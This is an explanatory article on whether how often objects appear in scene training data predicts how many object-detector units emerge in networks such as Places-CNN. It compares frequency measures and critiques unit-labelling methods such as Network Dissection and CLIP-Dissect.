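# Does object frequency in the training data predict which object detectors emerge in vision networks?

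## Scene networks, their hidden units and the question

In computer vision, scene recognition means naming the kind of place a photograph shows, such as a bedroom, a bookstore or an amusement park. Much of the work on it uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. A network's hidden units are the parts that compute the many thousands of intermediate values between the photograph and the answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that many hidden units in a scene network respond to particular objects, among them beds, lamps and people, although the training labels named only places. Some objects had several units each, but most had none. The question is what determines how many units an object gets, and the simplest candidate is how often the object appears in the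 training photographs.

### From a photograph to a scene label

A colour photograph of a bedroom, scaled to 227 pixels on each side, enters the network as a block of 227 × 227 × 3 numbers, where the 3 stands for red, green and blue. The network's first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network places a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and records the sum. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this until the filter has covered the whole picture. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, the filter has (227 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down, so it turns the photograph into a 55 × 55 grid of numbers.

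That grid is an activation map. A high value at a point means that the patch of the picture there matches the pattern in the filter's weights. A *unit* is one channel of a layer, meaning one filter and the map it produces. Because the same weights apply at every position, moving something in the picture also moves the response in the map. Fleuret, in *Convolutions*, calls this property equivariance to translation. A network therefore does not need separate units for lamps on the left and lamps on the right, so if several units respond to lamps, position is not the reason.

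The network then sets negative values to zero. In some layers it also shrinks the maps by max-pooling, which slides a 3 × 3 window over each map in steps of two and keeps only the largest value in each window. This reduces the 55 × 55 maps to 27 × 27. The next layer takes the stack of maps as its input and slides its own filters over them, so its units respond to combinations of the features the first layer detected.

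The network in question repeats this through five convolutional layers. It uses the design of AlexNet, which became widely known through the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in naming the objects in photographs. The 2014 study calls the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer pool5. This layer has 256 units, each with a map of only 6 × 6 values, so it represents the bedroom photograph as 9,216 numbers. These numbers pass through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, which do not preserve the spatial layout, and a last layer turns the result into one score per scene category. The network's answer is the category with the highest score. Pool5 is therefore the last layer where one can examine both what a unit responds to and where that thing is in the picture.

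The weights in these filters start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to bring the scores closer to the correct labels. The first layer usually ends up with similar filters whatever the task. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters as detectors of edges at various angles and blobs of contrasting colour. The contents of the later layers are much harder to predict before training.

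### How much of the picture a unit covers

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence a single value in its activation map. In the first layer this is just the filter's own 11 × 11 window. Deeper down it grows, since each value depends on a window of values that each depended on a window before. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width for a simple chain of layers:

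r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

where kₗ is the width of the window in layer l and sₗ is the step by which it moves. For AlexNet the sum is easy to follow. The first convolution gives 11 pixels. The first pooling step has a window of 3 and sits on a layer that moves in steps of four, so it adds 2 × 4 = 8 and makes 19. The second convolution, with a window of 5, adds 4 × 8 = 32. By pool5 the total is 195 pixels, most of the width of the photograph.

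In practice a unit depends on much less than that. Araujo and colleagues note that pixels near the centre of the field can affect the result through more paths and so carry more weight. To measure the region that matters, Zhou and colleagues took the images that activated a unit most strongly and covered each with a random patch, 11 pixels on a side, at one position after another, which produced about 5,000 altered copies per image. A large change in the unit's activation showed that the covered spot mattered. They centred each image's map of these changes on the point of strongest activation and averaged the maps.

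| Layer | Units | Size of each map | Theoretical field (pixels per side) | Measured field in the scene network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

A 72-pixel square covers about a tenth of the area of a 227-pixel-square photograph. In many interiors, that is enough to fit a lamp or a person's head and shoulders, but usually not the whole room, so the pool5 units work at roughly the scale of objects. They may still respond to things other than objects, since a stretch of carpet or a corner of the ceiling fits into the same square.

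### Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN

The 2014 study compares two networks with this architecture. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 object categories, and its top prediction is correct for 57.4% of test images. Places-CNN was trained on 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories and reaches 50.0%. Its images come from Places, a database of over 7 million labelled scene pictures introduced shortly before in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2014). Even people do not always agree on what to call a place, and MIT News' *Object recognition for free* puts human accuracy at about 80%.

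Each network started from random weights and trained only on its own dataset. For Places-CNN, no object labels influenced its training, even indirectly through weights taken from another network.

The two networks differ mainly in their later layers, which reflect the data each was trained on. A simple linear classifier trained on ImageNet-CNN's internal features identified scenes with 40.8% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for Places-CNN on the same test. The researchers also ran some 200,000 images, about half of them object pictures and half scenes, through both networks and picked out the 100 images with the highest average activation in each layer. In pool2, the networks hardly differed: object pictures made up 55% of the top 100 for ImageNet-CNN and 47% for Places-CNN. In fc7, the second fully connected layer, the shares were 78% and 24%.

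ImageNet and Places differ in which objects their pictures contain and how often those objects occur. They also differ in their labels, and so in what the network has to tell apart. Comparing these two networks therefore cannot separate the influence of the pictures from that of the labels.

### Objects without object labels

A scene network might not have developed units for objects, since textures and the overall layout of light and dark can each identify a scene fairly well. Antonio Torralba, a senior author of the study, told MIT News that the units might have stood for "parts of scenes that don't make any sense, like corners or pieces of objects". But there is a simple argument for expecting object units. A bedroom is a bedroom largely because of what is in it, and its furniture can stand almost anywhere, so the natural piece to detect is a whole object, such as a bed or a lamp. Faces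 are different because their parts keep a fixed arrangement, which means a face network can divide them up in many equally good ways.

The researchers first tested which parts of a picture the network's final answer depended on, without examining individual units. They took photographs that Places-CNN classified correctly and repeatedly deleted the segment whose loss least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. What remained was approximately the minimum the network needed. In one version of the test, a program divided the images into segments automatically. In another, the segments were objects that human annotators had outlined in images from the SUN database, a separate collection of scenes.

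In the minimal images of bedrooms, the bed remained in 87%, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In those of bookstores, a bookcase remained in 96%, books in 68% and shelves in 67%. Paintings remained in 81% of the minimal images of art galleries, and a carousel in 75% of those of amusement parks.

The figure for walls hints that a common object is not necessarily a useful one, since nearly every photograph of a bedroom contains a wall, yet the network could usually recognize the bedroom without it. But the test measures the output of the whole network, so it cannot show whether any single unit detects an object. The score could depend on the bed through many units that each respond to a fold of cloth or a straight edge, with no unit for beds.

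The researchers asked people to look at the images that activated each unit most and name what they had in common. People judged that 141 of the 256 units in pool5 of Places-CNN responded to objects, including fifteen that responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Units for the same object differed. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differed in the scale of the figures or in what the people were doing. Places-CNN had more object units than ImageNet-CNN, even though ImageNet-CNN was trained only on object labels.

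Such a unit is called an *object detector* because it matches an object class under a stated measure and threshold. The term is too generous, since the unit may not detect the object reliably. The other 115 units remain unexplained. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete, or that those units represent textures and parts that work alongside the objects. They do not rule out that the network uses such cues.

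All this comes from an early network. According to Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have taken over since 2021. The basic observation has held up among convolutional networks. *Places* (2016) describes the same progression from edges and textures to objects and parts of scenes in an AlexNet trained on a larger set of 365 scene categories. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also finds object detectors in VGG-16, a deeper network with 13 convolutional layers, again trained on scene labels alone. That study used the automatic labelling method from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which scores how well a unit's responses match annotated concepts. It also tested how switching off single units affected the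 network. The four units whose removal most harmed the recognition of ski resorts responded to things typical of ski resorts. Object units therefore appear without object labels in more than one network, and at least some of them contribute to the network's scene classification.

### Frequent objects or telling objects

Why buildings, people and lamps, then, and why fifteen, nine and six? Zhou and colleagues consider two answers.

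One possible explanation is frequency. A few kinds of object appear in photographs very often, and most appear rarely. A network trained on many pictures of an object has more opportunity to form a unit for it, and perhaps several. On this view, an object's *unit count*, the number of units that detect it, should increase with the number of times the object occurs in the training data.

The other is usefulness for the task. Training rewards a network only for telling scenes apart. Bedrooms, offices and kitchens all have walls, so detecting a wall hardly narrows the choice, while detecting a bed narrows it immediately. On this view, the units should detect the objects whose presence best separates one scene category from the others, however common or rare they are overall.

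For many objects, the two answers make the same prediction. Beds are common in pictures of homes and also help identify bedrooms, so finding a handful of bed units wouldn't show which answer is right. Better tests are objects for which the predictions differ, such as walls and floors, which are everywhere but barely help identify the scene, and carousels, which are rare but almost enough to identify it. The two answers are also compatible, because an object that never appears in the training pictures can't help classify them, and one that appears in a single picture helps little. The lamp units suggest that variation in shape matters too, since an object that comes in many shapes may need more units than one that always looks the same, however common or useful it is.

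The unit counts for Places-CNN come from one trained network, so they may partly reflect chance. MIT News reported that the group was still retraining the network from scratch to see whether detectors for the same objects would emerge each time.

If frequency determines which object detectors emerge, anyone with a labelled sample of the training pictures can predict them before training by counting the labels. Common objects would be expected to get units and rare ones would not, and the obvious remedy for a neglected object would be to collect more pictures of it. If the detectors depend on usefulness instead, the count alone is a poor guide. One would also have to know what the network must tell apart, and the same photographs with different labels could produce different units. An object could be clearly visible in half of the training pictures and still have no unit of its own because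 no scene label depended on it.

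## What object frequency means in a scene dataset

Testing whether frequent objects get more units requires a set of photographs in which someone has marked the objects, and a choice of how to measure frequency. The *instance count* of a class is the number of separate objects of that class across all the photographs. The *image count* is the number of photographs that contain at least one. The *pixel share* is the area the class covers, divided by the total area of the photographs. A picture of a lecture hall with 200 chairs adds 200 to the instance count for chairs but only one to the image count. If the chairs look small, the picture adds little to their pixel share.

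### Instances, images and pixels

The three counts can rank the same objects quite differently. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) introduced ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with nearly everything visible outlined and named. The current release has 25,574 training and 2,000 validation images, according to MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind it. The counts below come from a third-party catalogue page, Dataset Ninja's *ADE20K Dataset*. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying a class's average area in the images that contain it by the fraction of images that do.

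| Object class | Instances | Images | Approximate pixel share |
|---|---|---|---|
| window | 53,207 | 9,932 | 2.5% |
| wall | 39,322 | 14,701 | 20.9% |
| person | 30,050 | 6,897 | 2.0% |
| building | 18,253 | 7,364 | 10.1% |
| floor | 14,873 | 11,705 | 8.2% |
| sky | 12,699 | 11,831 | 12.1% |

Windows rank first by instances, since one façade can have dozens, but among these six classes they rank fourth by images and fifth by pixels. Sky ranks last by instances, because a photograph rarely has more than one, but second by both images and pixels.

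The same thing happens with furniture. In *objectInfo150.txt*, a file of class statistics for an earlier ADE20K training set, beds cover 2.3% of the pixels and lamps 0.26%, yet lamps appear in 3,089 images and beds in only 1,906. Someone predicting from pixel counts would therefore expect far more bed units than lamp units, but would expect the reverse from image counts. In their 2014 study of Places-CNN, Zhou and colleagues ranked objects by "object counts", which most likely means instances.

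Instance counts also depend on how annotators divide and name things. An annotator can label a shelf of books as forty objects or as one. In *Statistics of high-level scene context*, a study of hand-labelled photographs, annotators typically entered small grouped objects under a plural such as "books", so its counts are a lower bound. ADE20K has separate classes for "tree" (16,837 instances) and "trees" (10,546), and merging them would move trees from sixth place to fourth.

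Even a single careful annotator isn't fully consistent. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues had their expert annotator relabel 61 images after six months, and 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. Different names for the same thing, such as "car" and "truck", accounted for 6.0% of the pixels. Outside annotators are a bigger problem for counting. Two of them marked 16 segments per image on average, while the expert marked 29. The better of the two left objects covering 35.8% of the pixels unmarked, so the counts depend heavily on who does the labelling.

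### The long tail

On any of these counts, a few classes account for most of the total and most classes are rare. A common approximation is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in text:

f(r) = A / r

Here r is a class's rank from most to least frequent, f(r) is its count, and A is the count of the most frequent class. The second class occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often.

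The frequencies in the 2014 study come from SUN, the scene database mentioned earlier in connection with the minimal images. Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014), in *SUN Database*, counted 326,582 outlined objects in 5,650 classes and found that the class at rank r has approximately A / r objects. If the formula held exactly, the most frequent class would have about 35,000 objects, the hundredth about 350, and the top 50 together almost half of all objects. The rarest class would have six, but "xylophone" occurs just once in SUN, so the real tail is thinner than the formula implies.

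The most common objects in SUN are walls, windows, floors, ceilings and sky, which form the structure or background of a scene. Chairs, people, trees and cars follow. Walls appear in 330 scene categories, whereas soccer goals and X-ray machines appear in very few. Many of the most frequent objects could be in almost any scene, so their frequency is a poor guide to how useful they are for identifying the type of scene.

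Object frequencies in ADE20K are similarly skewed. Its 2016 version had 434,826 instances in 2,693 object classes, but only 270 classes had more than 100 instances and only 68 had more than 1,000. Pixel area is even more concentrated, with the 150 classes that have the most pixels covering 92.75% of the total. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues were still finding a new class about once every 300 objects.

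Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) point out in *LVIS* that more labelling does not remove the tail of rare classes, because it keeps turning up more of them. LVIS is a dataset built to study rare objects. Its first full version has 1,203 categories and about 100,000 training images. According to *MosaicFusion* (2023), a paper on synthetic training images, 337 of those categories appear in at most ten training images, 461 in 11 to 100, and 405 in more than 100.

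LVIS is a poor guide to the frequency of common objects, however. To save work, Gupta and colleagues had annotators label each category exhaustively in only some of the images, and they capped frequent categories at 1% of the images. People make up 30% of the labelled objects in COCO, which supplied the photographs for LVIS, but Gupta and colleagues expected no category in LVIS to exceed about 3%. COCO has a hand-picked list of only 80 categories. SUN and ADE20K are more suitable for the question of unit counts because their annotators labelled whatever was in the picture.

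### SUN labels and Places pictures

The Places photographs used to train Places-CNN had no object labels, so Zhou and colleagues took object frequencies from 8,220 fully annotated SUN images. These images came from the same 205 scene categories, and none duplicated a Places image. Their object frequencies serve as a proxy for how often each object was visible in the training pictures. The phrase "label frequency in the training data" is therefore misleading for this network, which never saw the object labels.

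The proxy's accuracy depends partly on sample size. The SUN sample has 40 images per scene category on average, compared with nearly 12,000 in the training set. Forty images are enough to establish that bedrooms usually have beds, but too few to estimate reliably how often an object appears if it is in only one bedroom in a hundred, so the estimates are weakest for rare objects.

It also depends on the mix of scenes. The frequency of an object in a collection is a weighted average over scene categories:

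f(o) = Σₛ p(s) × n(o, s)

where p(s) is the share of images that belong to scene category s, and n(o, s) is the average number of objects of class o in an image of that category. Two collections can agree perfectly about what bedrooms contain and still give different frequencies for beds, because one has more bedrooms. SUN's own mix reflects what an image search returns. Xiao and colleagues found many living rooms, bedrooms and bookstores but few airlocks or salt plains. They also asked seven people to note every half hour what kind of place they were in. Over 284 hours these people named only 54 kinds of place, and the distribution of their time looked quite unlike that of the SUN images.

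Object frequency also doesn't account for size. An annotator can outline a fork in a large photograph, and it counts as one object, just as a wall does. In SUN, the average fork takes up 0.09% of the picture. After scaling to 227 × 227 pixels, that leaves about 46 pixels, a patch roughly seven pixels on a side. A door knob, at 0.027%, gets about 14. The network's input therefore contains very little of these objects, even though they are labeled. More than 80% of SUN's object classes have an average area below a tenth of the image, so this affects many classes.

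The SUN frequencies are still useful because both collections show the same kinds of places, so walls, for example, are unlikely to be common in one and rare in the other. But mismatches between SUN and Places add noise to the frequencies, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If SUN frequency correlates modestly with unit count, the true frequency in Places could therefore correlate somewhat more strongly. Separately, the annotated images can bias which units a method finds.

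For ImageNet-CNN, by contrast, the object categories are the training labels, with about 1,300 images each on average. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues note that manual balancing makes ImageNet's distribution more uniform than that of a fully labelled scene collection. The frequencies of individual labels therefore have hardly any long tail whose effect one could measure.

Some objects are much more frequent than others once related labels are grouped. ImageNet has many animal categories, including many dog breeds. If 100 of 1,000 equally sized categories were breeds, a tenth of the training images would show dogs, although no breed would be more frequent than any other class. The 2014 study found 15 dog units in pool5 of ImageNet-CNN, along with several for dogs' legs, bodies and other parts. This fits the idea that frequent objects get more units, but it fits the usefulness account equally well,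 because a network that has to tell breeds apart needs fine distinctions among dogs. In this network, the frequency of dogs and the need to distinguish them both come from the same list of labels.

### Photographs and real rooms

Labelled photographs are also an imperfect record of the world. *Estimations of object frequency are frequently overestimated* (Greene, 2016) compared people's estimates of how often various objects occur in 16 kinds of scene with the share of labelled photographs that contained each object. People agreed closely with one another, but across six experiments their estimates were too high by 32% on average. The estimates changed little when people were told to imagine a single photograph, which might not show everything in the room.

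The photographs may explain some of that gap. Only 60% of the bathroom pictures in Greene's database contained a toilet, though presumably far more than 60% of real bathrooms have one. Greene acknowledges that photographers choose their framing and may leave things out for appearance.

In the 2025 conference abstract *Small, non-stationary, and hidden objects are often underrepresented in large-scale scene databases*, Basoeki, Wiesmann and Võ compared scene databases with real homes by having 91 participants report the presence and number of 79 chosen objects in their own rooms. The databases under-represented small and movable things such as shampoo, and things people put away, such as dishes and detergent. But they largely agreed with the participants' reports on specificity, meaning how closely an object is tied to one kind of room. A database could therefore be a fair guide to which objects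 identify a kitchen but a poor guide to how many of them there are.

This discrepancy matters for human vision. *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization* reports that people's own ratings of frequency and specificity predicted how they categorized scenes better than measures computed from ADE20K. A network trained on photographs, however, can learn only from those photographs. If toilets are missing from 40% of its bathroom photographs, the relevant frequency for the network is 60%, even if that figure is wrong for real bathrooms. For Places-CNN, it matters whether SUN and Places reflect the same photographic habits, which none of these studies measured directly.

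### What proportional sharing would look like

The simplest version of the frequency hypothesis is that objects receive units in proportion to their counts. An invented example makes the prediction concrete. Suppose that 50 object classes follow Zipf's law exactly and share the 141 object units found in Places-CNN. The class at rank r then gets

u(r) = 141 × (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50) ≈ 31.3 / r

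The most frequent class gets about 31 units, the second about 16 and the tenth about three. The class at rank 31 gets one, and every class after it gets less than one. Since a network cannot have half a unit, many of those classes would have none. A long tail would therefore produce several units for some objects and none for most even if usefulness played no role, so this pattern alone is not evidence against frequency.

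The unit counts in this example depend on the number of classes. With 2,693 classes, as in the 2016 version of ADE20K, the top class would get about 17 units and every class ranked below 16th would get less than one.

The choice of count matters at least as much. If units were shared in proportion to object frequency, the current ADE20K figures would give buildings about 14 units by pixel share but fewer than four by instances, and people about three by pixel share and six by instances. Places-CNN has fifteen units for buildings and nine for people, so pixel share comes close for buildings and instances come closer for people. The comparisons are rough, because ADE20K is not the Places training set either. But if sharing were exactly proportional and the proxy for frequency were good, the correlation between frequency and unit count would be close to 1, and Zhou and colleagues measured 0.54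 with the SUN counts.

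## How a unit is matched to an object

The correlation of 0.54 depends on both the SUN frequencies and how the researchers counted units. A unit produces only a map of activations, so a person or program has to decide whether the map matches lamps, lampshades, bright spots or bedrooms, and how close the match must be for the unit to count as a detector.

### Asking people what the images share

In the 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues had units labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut down to the region the unit responded to. They named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.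 To catch careless work, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could submit an answer only after marking all three as misfits.

A unit's *precision* is the share of its top images that fit the theme. If 50 of the 60 images show a lamp, the precision is about 83%. Zhou and colleagues included only units with a precision above 75% when they tallied the six groups. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold. To compare the units with object frequencies, they matched the workers' words to SUN's object classes by hand.

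Free naming lets workers report themes nobody anticipated, but it also lets them choose how broad the name is. Suppose a unit responds to lamps in 36 of its top 60 images and to candles in the other 24. If a worker names it "lamp", its precision is 60% and it fails. The broader name "light" raises its precision to 100%, so it passes, but it no longer clearly matches any one object.

The number of object units also depends on how workers separate objects from regions and surfaces. The study's examples of regions and surfaces are road and grass, and a worker could reasonably include walls, floors and sky, although these are among the most frequent object classes in SUN. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) asked new raters whether the 2014 descriptions were valid. The raters accepted the descriptions of 194 of the 256 units in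 conv5, the fifth convolutional layer, and 114 of those units responded to objects. The 2014 count for the same units, after pooling, was 141. The difference presumably comes from the rules for accepting and sorting descriptions.

### Network Dissection

Labelling units by hand is impractical for networks with thousands of them, so for Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues used images in which people had already outlined and named the contents. Their probe dataset, Broden, merges ADE20K with four other collections. Its roughly 60,000 images cover 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects as well as scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. A single pixel can have several labels, so a point on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms and kept only labels with at least ten images.

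The program runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map for each. It then sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. For a layer with 13 × 13 maps, 60,000 images give about ten million positions, roughly 50,000 of which are above the threshold. The program enlarges each map to the size of the annotations by interpolating between neighbouring values, and marks every pixel at or above the threshold. The marked pixels form a mask, M(k, x), that covers the active region of unit k in image x.

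The annotators' outlines give a second mask, L(c, x), for each concept c. The program measures how well the two masks agree by their *intersection over union*:

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σₓ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. Both counts cover all the images that have labels of the same type as c. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this IoU exceeds 0.04.

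Suppose a unit's active regions cover 500,000 pixels, lamps cover 400,000, and the two overlap in 60,000. The IoU for lamps is 60,000 / (500,000 + 400,000 − 60,000) = 0.071. Tables cover 2,000,000 pixels and overlap the active regions in 110,000, so the IoU for tables is 110,000 / 2,390,000 = 0.046. Both scores exceed the 0.04 threshold, but the unit counts as a lamp detector because its score for lamps is higher. Yet only 12% of its active area lies on lamps, and it covers only 15% of the lamps' area.

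Freiesleben (2023) objects in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues don't justify it. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. He adds that even the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%. Some of the mismatch comes from the method. A 13 × 13 map is too coarse to follow the outline of a lamp, and the fixed 0.5% threshold limits how much of a large object a unit can cover. But a low cut-off also admits units that are only loosely connected with the object.

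Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing raters 15 images per unit, with the active patches highlighted, and asking whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The raters didn't know whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase. For conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places, they judged 71% of the program's labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human labels. The figures were 75% and 90% for object units, and 39% and 96% for texture units.

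These percentages cover only units that already had a valid human description, so they don't show how often Network Dissection labels a unit that has no clear theme. They do suggest that about a quarter of its object labels are poor, and each poor label may move a unit from one object's count to another's. In conv4, for example, people described one unit as responding to windows, but Network Dissection labelled it "chequered", which is a texture, so it would be missing from the program's count of window units.

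The program also can't give a unit a label that Broden lacks. A unit that responds perfectly to an unlisted object will get either the name of something that overlaps with that object or no label.

### Segmentation models and language models

The 2020 study of VGG-16, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the human outlines with the output of a segmentation model, a second network that assigns each pixel to a concept. The researchers could therefore test the units on photographs that nobody had outlined, and they used validation images from Places365, which also supplied the training set. They raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1% and scored every unit against 1,825 concepts. The rest of the procedure, including the cut-off of 0.04, stayed the same.

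This removes one mismatch, since the probe and training images now come from the same source. But the program compares each unit with an imperfect reference, because the segmentation model's mean IoU with human annotations is 23.4% for objects. The model learned from ADE20K and may well be least reliable for rare objects.

The longer list of concepts also affects the object counts. The segmentation model covers 335 object classes but 1,452 parts, partly because the researchers split every object into top, bottom, left and right halves. A unit that responds mostly to headboards might now match "top of bed" better than "bed" and so count as a part detector. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the researchers found matches for 51 object classes and 22 parts. About 85% of the object classes therefore had no matching unit in that layer.

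*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) matches units to words without using object outlines. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, which converts images and phrases into lists of numbers so that matching images and phrases get similar lists. The method uses CLIP to compute how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each probe image. It then averages the unit's activation map for each image into one number and chooses the word whose pattern of fit across the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activation. The similarity measure that worked best in the paper's tests gives higher scores to words that fit the strongly activating images and lower scores to words that fit most images anyway, so a concept's frequency in the probe images directly affects its score.

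Methods for naming units can be tested on the output units of a scene network, because each unit stands for one known scene category. Using Broden's images and vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 58% of the 267 units whose category appears in Broden, and Network Dissection to 44%. In a separate evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, 65.5% of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match.

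The first test is less informative about hidden units that respond to objects. An output unit represents the whole picture, so averaging over positions loses little information. A hidden unit may respond only to pillows, but once the method has averaged the unit's map, it can't distinguish the pillows from the bedroom around them. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method sometimes returns a higher-level concept than it should. The method also always returns its best word, however poor the fit, so using it to count units requires a cut-off. Because it has a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it may label one unit "sofa" and another "couch", and someone then has to merge the labels. Its advantages are that it needs no annotated images and also works on vision transformers.

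### Hits, misses and false alarms

These methods use different measures of fit, and some don't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that responds to pets. The probe dataset contains six images (two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and the unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

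| Proposed label | Precision: active images that fit the label | Hit rate: fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", and the hit rate is perfect for "dog" and "cat" too. Only IoU singles out "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first measure recall and the second precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit is active.)

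The researchers turned the example into two tests. One randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels to make it too broad. A sound measure should give a clearly lower score in both cases. Five of the 18 measures they tried passed, including IoU and correlation. The 2014 study's approach of looking only at the most strongly activating images failed. The researchers regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a sound measure, and the fact that IoU passed doesn't justify any particular cut-off.

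The 2014 rule has another weakness, which is that it ignores objects that fail to activate the unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined how much this matters. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and recorded how units in its last three hidden layers responded to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. Since each photograph has a class label, they could count both the images a unit missed and the ones it responded to wrongly. For a given class and activation threshold, they computed:

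hit rate = images of the class above the threshold / all images of the class

specificity = other images below the threshold / all other images

informedness = hit rate + specificity − 1

Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that exceeds the threshold equally often with and without the object. For each unit, Gale and colleagues chose the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness.

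Unit 1199 in fc6, the first fully connected layer, would be a monarch butterfly detector by the 2014 rule, since 59 of its 60 most activating images show monarchs. But the dataset contains 1,241 monarch images, so the hit rate at that threshold is only about 5%. Even a perfect detector would reach only about 5%, because the threshold admits just 60 images. The 72 monarch images that don't activate the unit at all are stronger evidence against calling it a monarch detector.

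With a lower threshold, the unit finds most of the butterflies and reaches an informedness of 0.82, but it also responds to many other things. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs, although their other figures imply slightly less. They call this a false alarm rate, which can be misleading because they define that rate as the share of non-monarch images that are above the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, that share can't exceed 18%. Non-monarchs still make up nearly all the images above the threshold because there were roughly 720,000 of them and only 1,241 monarchs.

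Unit 255 in fc7, the next layer, has a precision of 0.97, also for monarchs. With its threshold set just high enough to exclude every image without a monarch, its hit rate is 8%, and no other unit in the study did better. This test is very strict, since a single odd photograph can greatly lower the hit rate. But across the units in the study, the correlation between precision and maximum informedness was also only 0.15. Selecting units by their top images therefore gives rather different units than selecting them by how well they separate a class from everything else.

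Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that this depends partly on how "object detector" is defined. Under one standard they consider reasonable, there should be a threshold at which the unit responds to most images of the object and most of the images it responds to show the object.

Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 is a counterexample from the 2020 study. Its active regions match airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. The researchers then tested it as an airplane detector on ImageNet, whose images the network was not trained on. A single threshold on the unit's highest activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the specificity, so guessing gives 50%.

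This result and the butterfly figures conflict less than they appear to. Balanced accuracy equals (informedness + 1) / 2, so the airplane unit has an informedness of about 0.71. By the same formula, the butterfly unit has a balanced accuracy of 91%, yet Gale and colleagues reject it as a detector. The airplane unit would probably fail their standard too. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the classes were equally large and the unit made errors at the same rate on airplanes and other images, only about 1% of the images above its threshold would show an airplane.

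The airplane result shows that one unit can carry a good deal of information about an object that wasn't among the training labels, and that this holds for new pictures. It doesn't show that the unit could pick out airplanes from a large collection without many mistakes. Gale and colleagues show that a unit's top images, even when they all show the same object, are a poor guide to how it responds to other images, so the 2014 labels are weak evidence of reliable detection.

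Their criticism is weaker against the idea that an object can have several units, because a low hit rate is expected when each unit responds to only one type of the object. Each of the six lamp units in Places-CNN responds to a particular type of lamp, so each should miss most lamps, even if together they detect lamps well. But the unit count may then measure how many types of lamp the network separates more than how well it detects lamps.

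Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and removing the unit changes the part the concept plays in the network's predictions. None of the matching methods tests the second condition, since they all compare activations with labels without changing the network.

### From matched units to unit counts

Network Dissection gives each unit at most one label, even when several concepts exceed the cut-off. Unit 225 in one layer of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, responds to both horses and dogs but is counted as a detector for only one of them. Any number of units can have the same label. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in ResNet, a much deeper network, match "airplane".

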